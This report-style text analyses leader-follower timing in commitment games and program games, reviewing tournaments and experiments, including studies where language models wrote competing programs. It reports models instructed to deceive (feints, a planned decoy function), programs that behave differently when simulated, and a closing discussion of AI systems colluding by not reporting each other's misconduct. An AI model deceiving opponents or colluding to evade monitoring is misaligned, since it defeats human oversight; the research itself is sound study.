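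Suppose two identical firms choose how much to produce. The first unit would sell for $12 more than it costs to make, and each further unit lowers the price by $1. Using the formulas in *Endogenous Stackelberg Leadership* (van Damme and Hurkens, 1996), each firm earns $16 if they choose simultaneously. If one chooses first, that leader earns $18 and the follower earns $9.

| | Firm 2 early | Firm 2 late |
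|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 early** | 16, 16 | 18, 9 |
| **Firm 1 late** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

Moving early is better for each firm whatever the other does, so both move early and neither leads. If the firms set prices for similar products, one may instead move early and the other late. The leader can then set a high price, knowing that the follower will also charge more than usual, and both can earn more than if they moved simultaneously.

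Lambertini (1998), in *Time Consistency in Games of Timing*, gives the general condition that a leader emerges if and only if some sequential outcome is better for both players than simultaneous play. Both must benefit because the follower has to be willing to wait. In Chicken, the follower gets −1, which is worse than the −0.53 from the mixed equilibrium. So if the drivers expect that equilibrium under simultaneous play, both choose to move early and neither leads.

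The drivers can avoid a race there because they learn each other's timing before they choose an action. In Hamilton and Slutsky's other model, the action-commitment game, a player who moves early must choose an action without knowing whether the other is also moving early. If two firms both commit to the quantity a leader would choose, they produce so much that neither makes any profit.

| | Firm 2 commits | Firm 2 waits |
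|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits** | 0, 0 | 18, 9 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 9, 18 | 16, 16 |

This is a game of Chicken in which each firm wants to be the only one that commits. Van Damme and Hurkens choose the leader by comparing the risks the firms take in committing. Suppose Firm 1 has higher costs, so that its first unit brings in only $10 more than it costs. Firm 1 would earn $0.89 more by leading than by moving simultaneously, but it would lose $4 overall if both firms committed. Firm 2 would gain $2.72 by leading and would still make $7 if both committed. Under this criterion, called risk dominance, the firm with lower costs leads, but the criterion doesn't select a leader when the firms are identical.

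In the laboratory, leaders are much rarer than the theory predicts. Huck, Müller and Normann (2002), in *To commit or not to commit*, had people play the action-commitment game and found that they often reached the simultaneous outcome and hardly ever one with a leader. Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013), in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, show that we should expect this if people think only a few steps ahead.

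The same analysis applies to program games. Suppose that the players choose their timing under observable delay, that both would defect if they submitted simultaneously, and that any leader would publish Copy. Each player then gets 3 if one submits early and the other late, and 1 otherwise. Both want a leader and neither cares who it is, so a short conversation or an agreed convention is enough to settle the order. If they have to guess, each might submit early with probability one half, and each would then get 2 on average.

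If the leader instead publishes Extract with *p* = 0.34, the leader gets 3.66 and the follower gets 1.02. Following is still better than mutual defection, but only by 0.02, so players are rarely willing to wait. In the mixed equilibrium, each player submits early more than 99% of the time, and only about 1.5% of games have a leader. Each player gets 1.02 on average.

If the players expect to cooperate under simultaneous submission, for instance because both would submit SameText, they don't need a leader, since each would get 3 anyway. Neither player would agree to follow a leader who publishes Extract, so both would submit early and cooperate.

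## What tournaments and experiments show

No recent study seems to have directly tested how submission order affects cooperation in program games, although older research on commitment may contain something close to such a test. It would need two groups playing the same game. In one group, the second player would read the first player's program before writing a reply, while in the other, both players would write without seeing the other's program. The closest experiments and tournaments instead vary who acts first, what players know about each other's earlier programs, and how much access the programs have to each other.

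### People who take turns

Ghidoni and Suetens (2022), in *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, varied the order of moves in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that people played without programs. Some participants chose at the same time as their partner. Others moved one after the other, so the second mover saw the first mover's choice. At a laboratory in Valencia, 540 participants each played 50 repeated games. After every round, there was a known 50% or 75% chance of another round with the same partner. Mutual defection gave each player 25 points per round, and mutual cooperation gave each 32, 40 or 48, depending on the treatment. A player who defected against a cooperator got 50 points, and the cooperator got 12.

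Standard theory predicts that taking turns makes no difference, because the same chance of another round is enough to sustain cooperation either way. Ghidoni and Suetens expected a difference because taking turns makes cooperation less risky. If the chance of another round is 50%, a game lasts two rounds on average. When mutual cooperation pays 40 per round, a second mover who has just seen the first mover cooperate can expect 80 points from cooperating too. Defecting would bring 50 now and an average of 25 afterwards, or 75 in total. The second mover also runs no risk in that round of getting only 12, the payoff for cooperating with a partner who defects. A first mover who understands this can cooperate as well. Players who choose simultaneously do run that risk, so they should cooperate only if they think there is a better than 72% chance that their partner will start by cooperating and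 continue as long as they do.

The table shows what happened in the first rounds of the last 20 games, after participants had had time to learn.

| Chance of another round | Payoff from mutual cooperation | Confidence a simultaneous player needs | Effect of taking turns on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 32 | Cooperating never pays | Little; near 0% either way |
| 75% | 32 | 81% | Up by about 40 percentage points |
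| 50% | 40 | 72% | Up by about 40 percentage points |
| 50% | 48 | 38% | Up by about 40 percentage points |
| 75% | 40 | 27% | No significant difference |
| 75% | 48 | 16% | Little; near 100% either way |

In the three treatments with large effects, both first movers and second movers who had just seen cooperation cooperated more than simultaneous players. This is consistent with the risk explanation, but risk doesn't explain everything, because second movers returned cooperation only 44% of the time in one treatment and 95% in another. In the treatment where cooperating never pays, a few participants accounted for most of the returned cooperation, apparently because they preferred to return a favour even when it lowered their own payoff.

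Second movers in the laboratory, unlike Anna in the farmers' game, had a reason to return a favour because there was a chance of another round. Taking turns then removed much of the fear of being exploited. The evidence is mixed when second movers have no such reason. Ghidoni and Suetens report that the effect of taking turns in one-shot experiments depends on the payoffs and the participants. They also cite a repeated experiment by Kartal and Müller in which taking turns raised cooperation by about 20 percentage points, even though cooperation wasn't an equilibrium.

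A follower who has read Copy is in a similar position to the second mover, because cooperating can't leave them with 0. Publishing a program first could plausibly reassure people in the same way, but this experiment didn't test that.

### Programs written by strangers

Twenty-one people entered a tournament on the forum LessWrong in 2013. Each program played a single Prisoner's Dilemma against every other program and received its opponent's source code. Entrants discussed strategy in public but submitted their code privately before a common deadline, so submission was simultaneous. Duclaux and colleagues later took three of their test programs from this tournament.

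Each program had ten seconds to answer. A program that failed to do so scored as if it had cooperated, but its opponent scored as if that program had defected. With the tournament's payoffs, a program that froze against a defector would get 0 and the defector 1. The organiser chose this rule so that nobody would gain by freezing or by making an opponent freeze.

The three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. The winner defected 80% of the time and scored 39 points, and the other two defected half the time and scored 38 and 36. They were partly lucky, because each pair of programs played only once. When a reader ran the tournament another 100 times, the winner dropped to third place and the other two to sixth and seventh.

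The program with the best average in the reruns cooperated with AlwaysCooperate and defected against everything else. It cooperated with AlwaysCooperate in order to pass a popular test. The organiser's sample program cooperated with any program that would cooperate with AlwaysCooperate, and one entrant had announced before the deadline that he had submitted a program of this kind. Any program could pass that test and then defect against the program that used it, as OBot does against TitForTatBot.

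The same program also waited nine seconds before defecting. An opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and score 0 instead of 1. The delay earned the program's author no extra points but pushed a rival down the ranking. A player in an ordinary program game, who cares only about their own payoff, would have no reason to include it. Tournament results are an unreliable guide to equilibrium play because entrants want to beat each other as well as score points.

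Many entries simulated their opponents, and several of those used a timer to stop in time. One entrant expected to meet many copying programs and wrote one with an extra check, but it never cooperated in the original tournament. Another program crashed whenever its opponent used a common command in an unexpected way. A program that searched its opponent's text for words such as "eval" and "thread" came last. At least seven of the 21 entries either acted at random or always cooperated, so programs designed to recognise sophisticated opponents found few.

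Simulation did much better in a follow-up contest in 2014, where programs played 100 rounds against each other. The eleven entries could simulate their opponents before each move, and eight did so at least some of the time. The organiser ran the contest 1,000 times, eliminating the weaker programs in stages. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final, cooperated with each other throughout and tied. All three simulated their opponents to work out whether they would punish defection, and cooperated with those that would.

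Two such programs don't loop forever, because each simulates later rounds of the match. A program choosing its move in round 98 may simulate its opponent in round 99, and the simulated opponent may then simulate round 100. The chain ends there because no rounds remain, just as occasional outright cooperation ends the chain in GroundedCopy. The last round was also a weak point, because in 32 runs another program won the final by defecting near the end of each match.

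The programs also had to deal with slow opponents. One finalist defected if its simulation didn't finish. Another kept its own simulations short so that opponents simulating it wouldn't run out of time.

### When some entrants can read the others' programs

Submission was partly sequential in Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, a contest on a site where people bet on future events. Each person could enter up to three programs but had to publish all except one, so anyone who waited could read most of the competing programs before writing their private entry. Matches lasted between 1 and 100 games, and the programs had no information about when a match would end.

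The organiser disqualified 20 of the contest's 62 entries. He removed eight before play began, mostly for changing variables that other programs could see. Another eight had syntax errors, and three gave invalid answers. The remaining one simulated a program that shut down the whole tournament whenever it detected it was being simulated. He disqualified none just for being slow.

The winner, a private entry, scored 85 points. It was the only program to beat the 84 points that each would have scored if all 42 remaining programs had always cooperated.

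1. Simulate what the opponent will do now, and what it would do in the next two games if the winner defected twice in a row.
2. If the opponent would cooperate now and then punish both defections, play tit for tat.
3. Otherwise, defect.

The winner avoided an endless loop by simulating its opponent against tit for tat instead of against the winner itself. The tournament's simulation function left traces that opponents could detect, so the winner built its own version, which stopped them from behaving differently when simulated. Copy is also vulnerable to opponents that behave differently in a simulation.

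The private entries in second and third place, with 80 and 76 points, relied at least partly on replies prepared for particular opponents, which was possible because those opponents were already public. Several other programs cooperated only with entries that had certain identification numbers. One entrant wrote three of these to help a program he was betting on. They favoured the winner, but the top five would have finished in the same order without them.

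The organiser published three programs at the start. Tit for tat scored 66, AlwaysDefect 57 and AlwaysCooperate 42, which put it last. A leader choosing between Copy and the two constant programs would rank them in the same order. This only weakly supports the theory, because tit for tat can also do well in repeated games when nobody has read it in advance, and many opponents didn't reply to the published programs.

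For a sequel on Manifold, the organiser planned three waves. Everyone would submit one program privately in each wave, and he would publish them all before the next. This would remove the advantage of submitting last, since submissions within a wave are simultaneous, but entrants in later waves could still study the earlier programs. He also changed the rule for programs that fail to answer, giving them 0 and their opponents 3, the most anyone could earn in a game. Making an opponent time out would therefore earn as much as exploiting a cooperator, an incentive that the organiser of the 2013 tournament had tried to avoid.

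### Language models as programmers

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had the language model Kimi K2 write the programs for both players. Each match had ten coding rounds. In each one, each side wrote a new program, and the two programs then played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Before writing a program, each side saw the full history and the program its opponent had used in the previous coding round. It didn't see the program its opponent was writing at the same time, although its own program received that text when the two played. Submission was therefore simultaneous within each coding round, but from the second coding round onwards, each side was replying to its opponent's previous program. This is weaker than replying to a leader, because the opponent could have replaced that program in the new round.

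Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave the model one of three goals: to maximise its score, to do so as cooperatively as possible, or to do so using deception where that helped. A second model, GPT-4o, then classified how each program responded to the opponent's previous program.

- Cooperative programs mostly defended themselves against exploitation. They were also the most likely to imitate the opponent.
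- Deceptive programs made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they used feints with any frequency.
- Score-maximising programs mixed defence with exploitation.

Only about 10% of the programs did not react to their opponent's earlier moves. All three types generally scored best against cooperative opponents, but they exploited them only moderately, and the deceptive programs didn't score much higher than their opponents.

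The classification of feints needs some caution because GPT-4o's input included a written plan for each program as well as the code. In one example, from a coin-collecting game on a grid, a deceptive plan called for a decoy function to hide that the program predicted its opponent's next move. The finished program makes the prediction but doesn't contain the decoy, so an opponent reading the code would have seen less deception than the plan described.

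The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first coding round and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they also became simpler, and many ended up as versions of tit for tat. The cooperation in the later rounds therefore probably came more from repeated play than from programs reading each other.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores in replicator dynamics, a model of a population in which types that earn more than average become more common. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the coin game, the score-maximising type always took over.

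In a separate test, two copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3, each wrote one program without seeing the other's. Their instructions were to write programs that cooperate with any similar-looking program, not just an identical one as SameText does. The programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves over 20 rounds. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. This suggests that programs written separately can avoid the problem of the extra space. However, the instructions also recommended cooperating first and falling back on tit for tat, which could have produced much of the cooperation without any comparison of texts.

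A follower also has to understand the leader's program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed models 239 programs and asked whether each would cooperate with AlwaysCooperate for ten rounds in a row. The best model was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time after the researchers replaced all the names in the code with meaningless ones. Programs that used randomness were harder to predict. If models could recognise programs that copy with similar accuracy, that would be well above the one-third confidence a follower needs. The models were from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

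### How much the programs can see

Duclaux and colleagues kept submission simultaneous and varied how much each program learns about the other. They first used the proof assistant Lean to check what happens when particular programs play each other. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines of code, and Lean verified every proof.

Duclaux and colleagues settled an open question by working out how Prover and its mirror image play against each other. The mirror image defects if it finds a proof that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates.

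1. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. It also turns any valid proof about them into another valid proof of the same length.
2. The swap therefore leaves the match the same, except that the players have changed places and all the actions are reversed. So one program must cooperate and the other defect.
3. Prover never cooperates with a defector, so Prover defects and its mirror image cooperates.

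Duclaux and colleagues then analysed a game with eight programs, including Prover, its mirror image, the two constant programs and several that simulate their opponents. Their payoffs are each 1 lower than those in this report, which makes no strategic difference. When programs could read each other fully, the game had three groups of equilibria. On this report's scale, players get 3 each in the first group, an average of 2.50 in the second and 1 in the third. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players submit Prover at least one time in nine.

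Replicator dynamics led every sampled population to full cooperation, even though mutual defection was also an equilibrium. Two entries in the payoff table are assumed because they depend on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs. If both assumptions are wrong, about 96% of populations still reach full cooperation.

Under partial transparency, a program receives a probability for each of the eight programs its opponent might be, instead of the opponent's code. It cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is high enough. Transparency ranges from 0, where the probabilities give no information about the opponent, to 1, where they identify it exactly.

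When programs require a probability of at least 80% and the signal reflects how similarly programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 ends in mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every simulated population reaches it. If programs require only 50%, full cooperation begins at 0.14, or at 0.07 if the signal reflects how similar the programs' code is. Programs that require certainty cooperate only under full transparency. Cooperation doesn't increase perfectly smoothly with transparency, since the simulated populations cycled without settling in a few narrow ranges of low transparency.

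Seeing more of a program helps cooperation only if it reveals what the program will do. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always switch to a program that looks the same to the opponent but takes a different action, equilibria without randomisation lead to the same actions as in the base game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. This could happen if a program could only run a fixed set of tests on its opponent, because the opponent could pass them all and then defect in the real game, much as the most successful program in the 2013 reruns did.

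The exact thresholds depend on which eight programs are available, and the players didn't choose or write them. Duclaux and colleagues repeated the full-transparency analysis with three other collections of programs. All the sampled populations reached full cooperation with two of these collections, and 97.5% did with the third.

Duclaux and colleagues argue that more cooperation isn't always desirable. Some methods for keeping AI systems safe rely on one system to report another's misconduct. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both would be better off if neither did, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation means that both stay silent. They call this collusion. Duclaux and colleagues tested only small programs, but they expect transparency to encourage collusion among advanced language models too. They suggest that designers should control how much such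 systems can learn about each other.
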